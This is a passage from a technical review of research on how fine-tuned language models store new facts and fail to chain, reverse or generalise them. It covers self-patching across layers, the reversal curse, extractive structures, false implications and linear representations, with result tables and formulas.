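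1. The researchers run the question through the fine-tuned model and save the vectors at the tokens of "embryo" after every layer. Suppose the model names the wrong drug.
2. They choose a source layer and a target layer, say 21 and 14.
3. They run the same question again. After layer 14, they replace the vectors at "embryo" with the ones they saved after layer 21, and let the remaining layers continue from there.
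4. They check whether the model now answers "Mecasermin".
5. They repeat this for all 784 pairs of layers. In 28 of these pairs, the source and the target are the same layer, so the patch changes nothing and the result is the model's ordinary answer.

Self-patching takes its vectors from the failed run itself, whereas ordinary activation patching takes them from a run that succeeded. So if self-patching produces the right answer, the model had already computed something useful at the name but couldn't use it at the layer where it was.

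| Model (STaRK-Prime) | Recall of single facts | Chaining, no patch | Chaining, best patch | Intersection, no patch | Intersection, best patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% | 79.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% | 77.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.4% | 10.2% | 31.6% | 87.4% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% | 79.5% | 92.1% |

On STaRK-MAG, the best patch raised Qwen2.5 7B's chaining accuracy from 6.8% to 31.0%. Chaining accuracy at least doubled in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

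For the "best patch" figures, the researchers counted a question as recovered if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and the successful pair could differ from one question to the next. They could pick the successful pair only because they already knew the answer, so 50.4% is an upper limit on what moving these vectors can recover. With 784 attempts per question, some successes will also be luck.

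### What the controls rule out

To measure the effect of luck, Dai and colleagues copied in the name's vector from a different, random question. This raised Qwen2.5 7B's chaining accuracy from 12.4% to only 19.4%. But they wrote the unrelated vector only into the layer it came from, which gives 28 attempts instead of 784. A full scan with unrelated vectors would have been a stricter control, and would probably have brought accuracy closer to 50.4%.

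The comparison of token positions is more informative. It used about 500 runs in which Qwen2.5 7B learned its facts but never answered the chaining question correctly.

| Where the researchers patched | Questions recovered |
|---|---|
| Tokens of the entity's name | 64.1% |
| Last position of the prompt | 40.3% |
| First relation | 19.9% |
| Second relation | 19.9% |
| A random position | 13.6% |
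| First position of the prompt | 4.9% |

Patching at the name is clearly the most effective, and patching at a random position roughly estimates how often a patch succeeds just by disturbing the model. Patching at the last position also recovers far more than chance, so not all the useful information is at the name.

Asking the model to reason in two steps before answering raised chaining accuracy in Qwen2.5 7B to 39.0%. That is less than the best patch achieved, but it didn't require choosing a layer for each question. When the model writes out its reasoning, it can name the bridge entity and then read that name from the text. The smaller models gained less (13.2% for the 1.5B version). On intersection questions, the same prompt halved the 7B model's accuracy to 39.8%, though part of this loss may come from the scoring, which counted any output without the label "Answer:" as wrong.

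The best evidence that the patches move a taught fact comes from running the training question, "Which gene or protein is expressed in embryo?", and copying the vector at the name in that question into the chaining question. In Qwen2.5 3B, largely the same pairs of layers worked as before, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two scans. The useful vector therefore already exists when the model answers the training question, so it can't depend on some peculiarity of the longer chaining question.

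### Do the facts sit in the wrong layers?

Dai and colleagues propose that fine-tuning stores new facts in early or late layers, where the model can easily recite them, while reasoning over several facts happens in the middle layers. They repeated the patching scan during training. Before the model could recall its facts, no patch helped. Once it could, patching between some pairs of layers gave the right answer, though the unpatched model still failed. In successful runs, the working pairs then spread until they included those with the same source and target layer, which means the model could answer on its own. In failed runs, the spread stopped before that point. By then the model recites its facts almost perfectly, so the loss is close to zero and further training changes the weights very little.

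Qwen2.5 7B eventually learned to answer its chaining question in 43 of the scanned runs. When it had just memorized the facts, it could answer without a patch in only 5% of those runs, but a patch could fully restore the answer in 63%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 12% and 73% of 26 runs.

The best source layers in the scans form two groups, one early and one late, and copying vectors from either group into the middle layers works. The early group fits the account less well. A late vector could plausibly carry a fact that the middle layers lack, but an early vector has been through less processing, and copying it into a middle layer skips the layers in between. Dai and colleagues conclude that early layers store some of the facts too. The skipped layers may also have added something harmful to the name's vector, such as a strong push toward the first fact's answer, and the patch may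 work by leaving it out.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested a simpler version of the layer idea in Llama 3 8B. They taught the first fact of each chain by training only layers 0 to 12 and the second by training only layers 12 to 24, so that the model would retrieve the facts in the right order. The model still answered two-hop questions at about chance when it had to reply without written reasoning. The staged training also weakened recall of single facts, which may have contributed to the failure, but the result suggests that storing each fact in suitable layers is not enough for latent two-hop reasoning.

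Dai and colleagues built a training method on their own diagnosis, called layer-wise representation self-distillation. It adds a term to the usual loss on the answer:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\frac{\lVert h_i^{\text{mid}} - h_i^{\text{deep}}\rVert^2}{\lVert h_i^{\text{deep}}\rVert^2}$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the entity's name, $h_i^{\text{mid}}$ is the vector of token $i$ halfway through the layers, and $h_i^{\text{deep}}$ is its vector three quarters of the way through. Training treats the deep vector as fixed, so the extra term pulls the middle vector toward it. If the squared distance between the two is 50 and the squared length of the deep vector is 100, the term is 0.5. The model trains only on single facts and is not patched afterwards.

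| Model | Chaining, ordinary fine-tuning | Chaining, with self-distillation ($\lambda = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

These are averages over three random seeds, and recall of single facts stayed above 97% in every model. The researchers chose the pair of layers by its chaining score on Qwen2.5 3B, which may slightly inflate that model's score, but the 1.5B version gained as much with the same relative depths. Applying the term to the tokens just before the name had no effect.

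The gains are small next to the best-patch figure of 54.2% for Qwen2.5 3B, partly because self-distillation uses one pair of layers for all questions. But on the chaining questions, training reduced the relative distance in the formula from between 0.34 and 0.71 to about 0.001, almost exactly as intended, and the models still got more than 80% of those questions wrong. If the only problem had been a useful vector in the wrong layer, such close alignment should have helped more. Pulling layer 18 toward layer 11 also worked about as well as the reverse (15.9% against 15.3%), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the facts are mainly available in the deeper layers.

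### The same fact in another wording

Jang and colleagues tested recall of single facts, without any reasoning. They invented 2,000 pairs of countries and capitals and trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, in two stages. In the first stage, one copy of the model saw 1,000 of the pairs only as statements ("The capital of A is B."). Another copy saw the same pairs in five forms, including "Capital of A: B." and a question followed by its answer. In the second stage, both copies trained on identical statements about the other 1,000 countries. Any difference in how they recall those later facts must come from the first stage.

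| Prompt about a country from the second stage | Trained first on statements only | Trained first on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

The copy that had seen only statements completed them almost perfectly but never produced the capital after a list item. Its list score stayed at zero even with four times as much training in the second stage. The copy trained on five forms could also use those forms for facts it had never seen in them. Other facts, and even false ones, could teach the forms. Training on currencies raised the list score to 90.0%, and training that paired every country with another country's capital raised it to 63.9%.

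But the transfer was narrow. The list item differs from one of the training forms only by a dash, and performance improved little on the two prompts that shared no pair of adjacent tokens with any training form. The biography experiments showed that varied training text also helps a model link a name to its facts, but here the varied text was about other countries.

Whether the model answered correctly depended on the last words before the answer. When Jang and colleagues replaced the colon in "- Capital of X:" with "is" (giving "- Capital of X is"), the statement-only copy answered correctly 94.8% of the time. They then examined the vector at the last position of the prompt, which they call the context state. They ran "The capital of X is", saved the vector at "is", and wrote it over the vector at the colon in "- Capital of X:", at the same layer.

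| Source of the vector (layer 4) | Correct capitals after the list item |
|---|---|
| No patch | 0.0% |
| Statement about the same country | 96.3% |
| Statement about a different country | 95.1% |
| Statement about a currency | 94.6% |
| Statement about a population | 92.8% |
| "The weather today is" | 73.4% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.0% |

The reverse patch, which writes the list item's vector into the statement, lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%. Patching at the country's name left accuracy at zero in all seven layers tested (layers 0 to 6 of the model's 24).

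A vector from another country's prompt can't contain X's capital, so the patch must supply the form of the query, and the model still has to retrieve the fact. In the earliest layers, the patch does little more than replace a colon with the word "is". In deeper layers, the vector contains more. By layer 6, the vector from "The weather today is" restored only 1.8%, while vectors from statements that name an entity still restored at least 70%.

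The context state also affects learning. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues trained a model on the same statements about the new countries, but at the position before each answer they added a direction that moved the context state toward the one other forms produce. After training, with the direction removed, the model correctly answered 94.3% of prompts of the form "The capital of X:", up from 2.4%, even though that form was not used to compute the direction. Training with a random direction of the same size gave 10.0%. So the model links a new fact to the state in which it learned to produce the answer, and a prompt that leads to a different state may fail to retrieve it.

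### Why the repairs work in different places

The failed patch at the country's name is weak evidence against Dai and colleagues, though the two studies seem to disagree about where the problem is. The vector at the country's name, X, depends only on X and the words before it, which are "The capital of" in one prompt and "- Capital of" in the other. The two vectors should therefore be nearly the same, and swapping them should make little difference whether or not the capital is stored there. Self-patching makes a much larger change because it replaces the name's vector with one from a different layer. Jang and colleagues did not move vectors between layers, so their result can't show that the capital isn't stored at the name.

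Their own data suggest that the model still uses the name. When the last position's vector comes from another country's prompt, the model produces X's capital anyway, so information about X must reach that position afterwards, from X's name. This fits both pathways found in the film experiments, since both require attention at the last position to read the name.

The tasks also place different demands on the model. After "- Capital of X:", the model needs one fact for the next token. In the embryo question, it has to identify IGFBP3 as an intermediate step, without being prompted to name a gene, and then use it to find a drug. "Embryo" is also the last word of the phrase that describes the gene. Its vector can include information from "expressed in" as well as the name, so a patch there changes how the model represents the whole phrase. Dai and colleagues also found part of the repair at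 the last position, as Jang and colleagues did, since patching there recovered 40.3% of the failures on the chaining questions.

The two studies also differ in their facts and training. Dai and colleagues taught new facts about mostly real entities through question-answer pairs and tested them with questions. Jang and colleagues taught facts about invented pairs through statements and tested them with other kinds of prompt, so their test wording was much more likely to differ from the training wording.

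The choice of model may matter most. Jang and colleagues did their detailed analysis on a model with 410 million parameters. After the same training on statements only, Qwen2.5 1.5B already answered 60.3% of the list items without any patch, presumably because it had seen many such lists in pretraining. Llama 3.2 1B answered only 4.8%, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. But the chaining failure was severe in all six models that Dai and colleagues tested, including Qwen2.5 1.5B, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the knowing-using gap. Applying both patches to the same facts in the same model would show how much the two failures overlap, but neither study did this.

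### A word to say or an entity to use

In both findings, fine-tuning prepares a fact for the position where the model learned to output it. Balesni and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation for two-hop questions. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To find the birthplace of Russ's spouse, it needs "Hay" as an input to the next lookup, and a vector suited to producing the name may not work as that input.

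Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this idea on changed facts about known entities. In one example, the model learns that a person is now a citizen of Japan and must then name the head of state of that person's country. This requires combining the new fact with one learned in pretraining. On 213 such questions, ordinary fine-tuning gave 30% accuracy in each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Many of the wrong answers named the intermediate entity, such as "Japan" instead of its head of state.

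Shi compared the vector at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge ("the country of citizenship of" the person) with the original model's vectors for the old and new countries, taken from sentences like "This is about Japan". At layer 24 of Qwen2.5 7B, the phrase's vector was closer to the new country's in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and 38% afterwards. The fine-tuned model could state the new fact, but in most questions the phrase still stood for the old country. Writing the original model's vector for the new country into the phrase raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%, so the second lookup worked more often when it had the right input.

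This supports Dai and colleagues on where the problem lies, because the patch has to go in before the late layers, but it gives less support to their explanation of the cause. They argue that the useful vector exists but is in the wrong layer, while Shi finds that ordinary fine-tuning usually doesn't produce it in the layers where the second lookup reads it. Shi therefore trained the phrase's vector directly toward the original model's vector for the new entity, and accuracy rose to 71% in Qwen2.5 7B.

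Self-distillation did not help on these questions. It scored 23% with Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 30% for ordinary fine-tuning, and 11% with Llama 3 8B. Qwen2.5 7B also retained only 55% of its unrelated factual knowledge, compared with 83% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, Shi used the published settings for self-distillation but tuned the competing method on separate development questions. The task also differed, because each run replaced one existing fact instead of adding 1,000 new ones. The result is therefore better evidence that self-distillation is not a general remedy than that it fails at its intended task.

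Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts linking fictional people to real things, such as a favorite programming language, and then asked who created that language. The model answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing out its reasoning. When both facts were invented and appeared in separate documents, it did no better than chance. On a version of the first test, Shi measured Llama 3 8B's accuracy at 17% after ordinary fine-tuning and 49% with the new training term, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity directly.

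Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer a reason why models do worse when the second fact is also new. They trained a small transformer from scratch on symbolic facts, together with some worked two-hop examples. The model learned to combine two facts when the second had appeared as a second step in those examples, but failed when it had seen the second fact only by itself. In the failures, the lower layers built a usable vector for the bridge entity, but the upper layers had only learned to turn a finished answer into an output. Training the upper layers further on the same single facts, supplied as internal vectors, substantially improved the failing cases. The chains in Dai and colleagues' data consist of two new facts, so models may fail on them for this reason as well as because of a poorly formed bridge. If so, a patch at the first entity's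 name could repair only part of the failure.

Models have the same weakness with facts from pretraining, but it is milder. Shi's three models correctly answered 51 to 54% of the two-hop questions using their original facts, compared with 30% after fine-tuning replaced one of those facts. The higher figures may still overstate how well models reason with pretrained facts. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model may have memorized the answer to a question about real entities from text that contains both facts. Shi also used the new training term to retrain Qwen2.5 7B on first-step facts it already knew. Accuracy on two-hop questions with unfamiliar second steps rose from 75 to 89%, although the model learned nothing new about the entities.

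## Why do taught facts come back in one direction and not the other?

A model may fail to recall even a single taught fact when the question starts from something it has only learned to produce as an answer. A model trained on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" can often state what Daphne Barrington directed, but it can't name the director of *A Journey Through Time*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* and measured how complete it is.

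### The reversal curse

GPT-4 invented the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random, so a model couldn't have learned the facts in pretraining. Thirty facts always appeared with the name first, as in the sentence about Barrington. Another 30 always appeared with the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". A further 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases in each order used, for a total of 3,600 short documents. The table shows how often GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), after fine-tuning on these documents, gave exactly the right answer to newly worded prompts.

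| Order in the training text | Given the name, state the description | Given the description, state the name |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 0.1% | 96.7% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because it is harder to match a whole description word for word than a name.

A model could score zero and still have learned a weak link, so Berglund and colleagues also checked probabilities. They gave the model a description from the name-first facts and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random one. They found no significant difference in three training runs at each of four model sizes. In 11 of the 12 runs, the right name was on average slightly less likely than the random one.

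None of the changes tested made the models recall the facts in reverse, including other settings, a Llama model, a larger dataset and training on instructions instead of statements. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch on invented biographies, even when the wording varied.

Facts from pretraining show a similar asymmetry. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it named them 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is tentative, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training data contained, and the model may decline some questions about private people. But Llama-1 base models, which had no training to refuse, were also much better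 at naming the parent. Models may recall facts about famous people in both directions because pretraining text states those facts in both orders, while text about an obscure person may use only one.

### Which name gains the fact

Berglund and colleagues suggest that the training objective may explain the asymmetry. When the model reads the sentence about Barrington, it has to predict the film from her name, and training may change the representation of her name so that it contains the film. The model never has to predict her name from the film, so nothing changes the film's representation in the same way. They offer this only as a sketch and did not examine the model's activations, but it fits the subject enrichment that Geva and colleagues observed.

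If the explanation is right, a model can answer questions about a taught entity even when fine-tuning has added no facts to its representation of the entity's name. For example, the fine-tuned GPT-3 names Uriah Hawthorne almost every time when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, but can't describe him when given his name. A researcher who examined the vector at "Hawthorne" would probably find little there, and might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning never creates enriched names. This problem is especially likely in question-answer fine-tuning when developers exclude the question from the loss. If the invented person appears only in answers, the model never has to predict anything about the person from the name during training.

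Two other papers support the link to the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model family pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A fine-tuning method designed to avoid the curse raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept the usual objective but trained on every text twice, the second time with the word order reversed and the names intact. The example sentence would become "*A Journey Through Time* of director the is Daphne Barrington". Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation.

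### The same text in the prompt

A model can reverse a fact it reads in its prompt even when it fails to reverse the same fact after learning it in fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash and Berglund and colleagues' data. They put the whole training set in the prompt of one copy of the model and fine-tuned another copy on it. Both had to pick the right name for a description from four options, scored by probability. The model with the data in its prompt was almost always right, the fine-tuned model was almost always wrong, and the original model, which had seen none of the data, performed near chance.

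The fine-tuned model did worse than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues found that it always preferred names it had been trained to produce as completions, whatever the description, so it passed over names like Barrington's, which had appeared only at the start of sentences. This preference also makes the probability test by Berglund and colleagues harder to interpret. If the test's random names included some from the description-first facts, the model may have favored those names strongly enough to hide a weak link to the correct one.

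Adding the missing direction to the training data solves the problem. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model rephrase and reverse each training sentence, and infer what followed from each document given all the others. After fine-tuning on the originals and these additions, their model handled reversals about as well as it did with the data in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues' models did not benefit from training on facts about other people in both orders, so the reversed text apparently has to be about the entity in question.

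The failure is less complete when an entity belongs to a larger body of facts. Lampinen and colleagues replaced the words in a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects with invented ones, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes", for example. They wrote 2,200 short articles about this invented world, and after ordinary fine-tuning the model reversed relations more often than chance. They suggest that other facts can help the model reverse a relation. If it learns that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact associates eagles with birds even though no sentence says that eagles are birds.

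The benefit was limited for categories with only one training fact, which stated their parent category. After fine-tuning, the model rarely identified the properties that such a category should inherit, and putting the articles in the prompt hardly helped either. The same may be true of an invented entity with a single taught fact. These results come from one model choosing among given options, which is easier than producing an answer unaided. The invented words may also have made it harder for the model to reason over a long prompt.

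### How a taught fact leads to its implications

Models can still apply a fact learned in fine-tuning beyond the sentences that state it. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) taught the open model OLMo-7B invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo". The model then tended to complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese", although no training sentence about John Doe mentioned a language. It had already learned in pretraining that people in Tokyo speak Japanese. Most of the failures in the previous section involved two taught facts, which is a harder case.

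Feng and colleagues divide the parts of the network that produce such an answer into three groups. Each part is an attention head or an MLP block at a particular layer and token.

- Informative components store the new fact in their changed weights. They turn a representation of John Doe into one of Tokyo.
- Upstream components process the prompt and supply the informative components with the input they respond to, here a representation of John Doe.
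- Downstream components turn the output of the informative components into the answer, here by getting from Tokyo to Japanese.

To find the informative components, the researchers ask what happens if a single component of the pretrained model gets its fine-tuned weights. If $R$ is the log probability of the right answer, $W_C$ the pretrained weights of component $C$ and $W'_C$ its fine-tuned weights, its informative score is

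$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R$$

If the swap raises the log probability of "Japanese" from −3 to −2, the score is 1. For the downstream score, the component keeps its old weights but receives the input it would get in the fine-tuned model. For the upstream score, the researchers replace the component's output with a constant and measure how much more this hurts when the later layers have fine-tuned weights than when they have the old ones. Testing every component separately would be slow, so they estimate all three scores from gradients.

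They compared two kinds of implication. The new fact supplies the first step in a first-hop implication, as with John Doe and Tokyo, and the last step in a second-hop implication. For example, in the second-hop case, the model learns "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and must then complete "The mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji temple is". The model learned the temple's location in pretraining, so only the mayor is new.

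According to the scores, the new fact is in different places for first-hop and second-hop implications. For first-hop implications, the informative components were mostly MLP blocks in the early and middle layers at the tokens of the person's name, including the first as well as the last. For second-hop implications, they were mostly late MLP blocks at the end of the prompt, with some contribution from late attention heads. These locations resemble the enrichment and recall pathways in the film experiments.

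Feng and colleagues then fine-tuned the model again with some layers frozen at their pretrained weights. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the possible answers, where 0 means the model always ranked it first.

| Frozen layers | First-hop implication | Second-hop implication |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All 32 (no training) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

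The model recalled the taught fact perfectly in every version with some trainable layers. Asking about the fact directly therefore doesn't reveal whether it is stored in the early layers or the late ones, but its location determines which implications the model can reach. Fine-tuning isn't targeted at the implications later questions will need, and Feng and colleagues found that it stores the fact in many layers at once.

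The same mechanism may explain why reversal fails, although Feng and colleagues did not test this. When the model learns that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, late layers at the end of the prompt learn to produce "John Doe" from a representation of Tokyo's mayor. A question about John Doe gives those layers a different input. Feng and colleagues note that fine-tuning often changes a component's weights in only a few directions, which has no effect on inputs outside those directions. So the new fact would be in the weights, but the name "John Doe" would not activate it.

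The rank is a lenient measure because the model only has to order a small set of candidate answers. Feng and colleagues also found that implications often appeared only at certain learning rates, and they focused on the rates where the effect was most reliable. Their results therefore show that this route exists in a 7-billion-parameter model, but not how often ordinary fine-tuning creates it.

### Where the extraction comes from

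The model already had the downstream components before it learned about John Doe. Feng and colleagues propose that a model acquires these components in pretraining, when it trains on an implication of a fact it has already stored. It can then reduce its loss either by memorizing the implication or by learning to derive it from the stored fact. If the implication comes first, the model has no stored fact to derive it from.

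One experiment used an invented rule to test whether the order of training data affects how well a model generalizes. It assigned a random animal to each city and linked two made-up relations, so that if Tokyo's animal is the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". A model was trained first on both kinds of sentence about one set of people, then only on "dax" sentences about new people. The test was whether it could complete "wug" sentences about the new people. It did much better when the first stage had presented the facts before their implications, or mixed the two, than when all the implications came first. All three versions had learned the first-stage sentences. Results from three other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave further support. OLMo-7B generalized a little even with the implications first, so some unknown second mechanism must also contribute.

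The team also transferred the rule between models. They subtracted the weights after the first half of the facts-first training ($W_F$) from the weights after all of it ($W_{F,\text{Impl}}$), and added the difference to a model that had learned different cities for the same people ($W_{F'}$):

$$W_{\text{graft}} = W_{F'} + \left(W_{F,\text{Impl}} - W_F\right)$$

This form of weight grafting adds a change to all of the weights at every token, unlike in the film experiments. It improved the average rank of the animals that matched the new cities from 9.13 to 1.13. A change taken from a model trained only on the implications barely improved that rank, to 8.38. The animals that belonged to the original cities also rose to an average rank of 3.30, which suggests that the model had partly memorized them.

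A model can recall facts about a taught entity using extraction mechanisms it learned on other entities. If "John Doe" activates the model's representation of Tokyo in the right layers, the model can apply the processing it already uses for Tokyo. The new name needs to be linked to something familiar in a form the model's existing components can use.

### When the implication is false

The same ability can lead a model to attach false facts to a taught entity that it was never taught. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on fictitious people in five groups. Everyone in a group shared a fact and an implication, such as living in Paris and speaking French. The training data stated the fact for everyone but the implication for only 20%, and the test was whether the models could supply it for the rest.

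One version paired each city with its real language. Others used invented pairings, such as cities with the wrong language, countries with programming languages, professions with colors, and sports with kinds of music. The team measured the average rank of the expected answer among ten candidates (the five facts and the five implications), with 0 again the best. Guessing at random among only the five implications would give an average rank of 2.

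For the real cities and languages, all five models had average ranks of 0.13 or lower. For the invented associations, 10 of the 20 results were below 1, so the models had often learned to infer, say, a person's programming language from the country where they live. But three results were above 2. Qwen-2-7B had an average rank of 4.55 on the cities paired with the wrong language, about what random guessing among ten candidates would give. Pretraining probably makes the real languages easier to learn and the false ones harder.

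Huang and colleagues call the invented cases hallucination and argue that they come from the same mechanism as valid inference. The training data supports both equally well, because within each group, everyone whose implication the text stated had the same one. A correct conclusion about a person the model was taught about is therefore not evidence that the model has worked out why it should be true.

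To explain why so few examples suffice, Huang and colleagues analyzed a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP blocks. If the attention weights are fixed, the score of answer $a$ for a name $s$ and relation $r$ is

$$f((s,r),a) = W(a,s) + W(a,r), \qquad W = W_O W_V^{\top}$$

The matrix $W_V$ determines what attention reads, and $W_O$ determines what it writes. Suppose the training data includes "Alice lives in Paris", "Alice speaks French" and "Raul lives in Paris". This data doesn't determine the value of $W(\text{French}, \text{Raul})$.

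Training $W$ as a single matrix leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. That solution has no reason to link Raul to French more than to any other language, so the model can only guess. Transformers train $W_O$ and $W_V$ separately, however, which favors a small nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values). This norm is small when many columns repeat the same pattern, and the cheapest way to store Raul is to give him a column similar to Alice's, which includes French. For people whose implication was missing from training, Huang and colleagues prove that

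$$f((s,r),a^*) - f((s,r),a') \ge \min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{train}}}{m_{\text{test}}}},\, 1\right\}$$

where $a^*$ is the expected answer, $a'$ any other answer, $m_{\text{train}}$ the number of people per group with both statements and $m_{\text{test}}$ the number with only the fact. The scale is such that the corresponding gap is at least 1 for every training example. With 20% and 80% of the people, the bound is $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$. It depends only on the ratio, so even a few people per group are enough, and it makes no difference whether the association is real.

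In this toy model, Raul's name itself becomes linked to French, although no sentence says he speaks it. In the account by Feng and colleagues, the name leads only to the city, and later layers derive the language when a question needs it. The two accounts predict different vectors at a taught name, but Huang and colleagues measured only answers in their experiments on large models. The toy result can't show which account is right either, because a single layer can't do what later layers do in a real model.

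### Active and inert facts

The evidence so far concerns what a model can do with a new fact. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, asked which existing facts a model can build new ones on. In a given task, they call a fact active if the model can build on it, and inert if the model can recall it but can't build on it.

One experiment started from relations the model had learned in pretraining, such as the continent of a place, and replaced the answers with arbitrary labels. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". The model then trained on sentences about some of the places, set in an imaginary novel so that they wouldn't contradict the real world. In one prompt, each entry in a book has an emblem showing an animal, and the emblem of Italy shows the crab. Continents never appear in the training sentences. The test is whether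 a model that has learned that Paris goes with the crab also assigns the crab to Munich, which it didn't see in training.

Mehri and Schütze measured three things for each of 70 relations in 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

1. *Recall* is how often the original model prefers the right answer to the original question, such as which continent Paris is on.
2. *Pre-linearity* is how well a linear probe can read that answer from the original model's vector at the last token of the name. The researchers first compress the vectors to the 16 directions along which they vary most. They always test the probe on names it wasn't trained on and subtract the score of always choosing the most common answer.
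3. *Generalization* is how often the fine-tuned model prefers the right animal for the names left out of training.

Averages weight each possible answer equally, so a model can't score well on a relation with many European places just by always answering "Europe".

Across the 70 relations, Pre-linearity correlated with Generalization at 0.87 to 0.92 in every model, while Recall correlated with it at only 0.63 to 0.74. Holding Recall constant lowered the correlation for Pre-linearity to 0.79 to 0.86, while holding Pre-linearity constant lowered the correlation for Recall to 0.40 to 0.58. The correlation for Pre-linearity was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling together for Recall, the number of answers, the number of training names and how often the names occur in a large text corpus. Other animals and other kinds of label gave almost the same result.

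The mistakes fit the same pattern. If a model gives Munich the zebra, it has in effect placed Munich in Asia. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the models' errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors among the names. The original model's own top three accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. Most errors matched neither set of answers, but the probe clearly predicted errors better than the original model did.

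A likely reason is that training finds a change that works for many names at once. If the vectors at Paris, Rome and Madrid share a direction for Europe, the model can learn the crab by connecting it to that direction, and Munich gets the crab too. If the model recalls the continent in a more complicated way, or only at the end of a sentence that the continent completes, training may have to connect each name to the crab separately. This matches the preference for shared patterns in the toy model by Huang and colleagues. However, Mehri and Schütze's evidence is correlational, because they did not vary how linear a relation is and measure the effect. The probe also uses only 16 directions, so a low score can mean that the answer is readable but makes up little of the difference between names.

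### What an invented name starts without

The crab experiment used only real names, so any conclusion about invented ones is an inference. The new relation can extend to Munich because pretraining already gave Munich's vector something in common with that of Paris. An invented town's vector has nothing like this beyond what the town's spelling suggests. If a model learned that the town is in Europe but stored this only as a response to the question about its continent, training on Paris and the crab would not extend the relation to the town, even if the model always named its continent correctly.

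Models can sometimes apply learned implications to invented names, however. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the model extended implications to fictitious people from others in their group, and it did the same for the new people in the "dax" experiment. In both cases, the model had trained on the rule with other invented people, using the same kind of sentence that later introduced the new names. A model may find it easier to store a new name in a compatible form when its training includes examples that use that form. The crab experiment is different because pretraining could not have prepared the names for a relation that didn't exist yet.

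To test taught entities directly, researchers could adapt the design by teaching a model the continents of invented towns, checking that it recalls them, measuring Pre-linearity at the towns' names, and then training it on the animals of some of the towns. Comparing them with a matched set of obscure real towns would show how much of any difference comes from the way the model learned the facts. If Pre-linearity is what matters, varied documents that name the town before its facts should make those facts active more often than a few question-answer pairs that give the town only as an answer.

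## Does fine-tuning change one entity or the whole model?

Suppose a model trains on thousands of documents about an invented hockey player, and hockey words then rank high at the last token of his name. The model may have learned facts about him. But the training may instead have pushed the model's activations toward hockey on every text, in which case the same words would rank high at any other name. The model would then have learned the topic of hockey without representing the player.

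Answers can mislead in the same way. The model that Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained on invented events improved almost as much on questions about events missing from its training data. To see what an experiment has to separate, let $\Delta(s)$ be the change that training makes to the vector at a name $s$:

$$\Delta(s) = h^{\text{ft}}(s) - h^{\text{base}}(s) = g + e(s)$$

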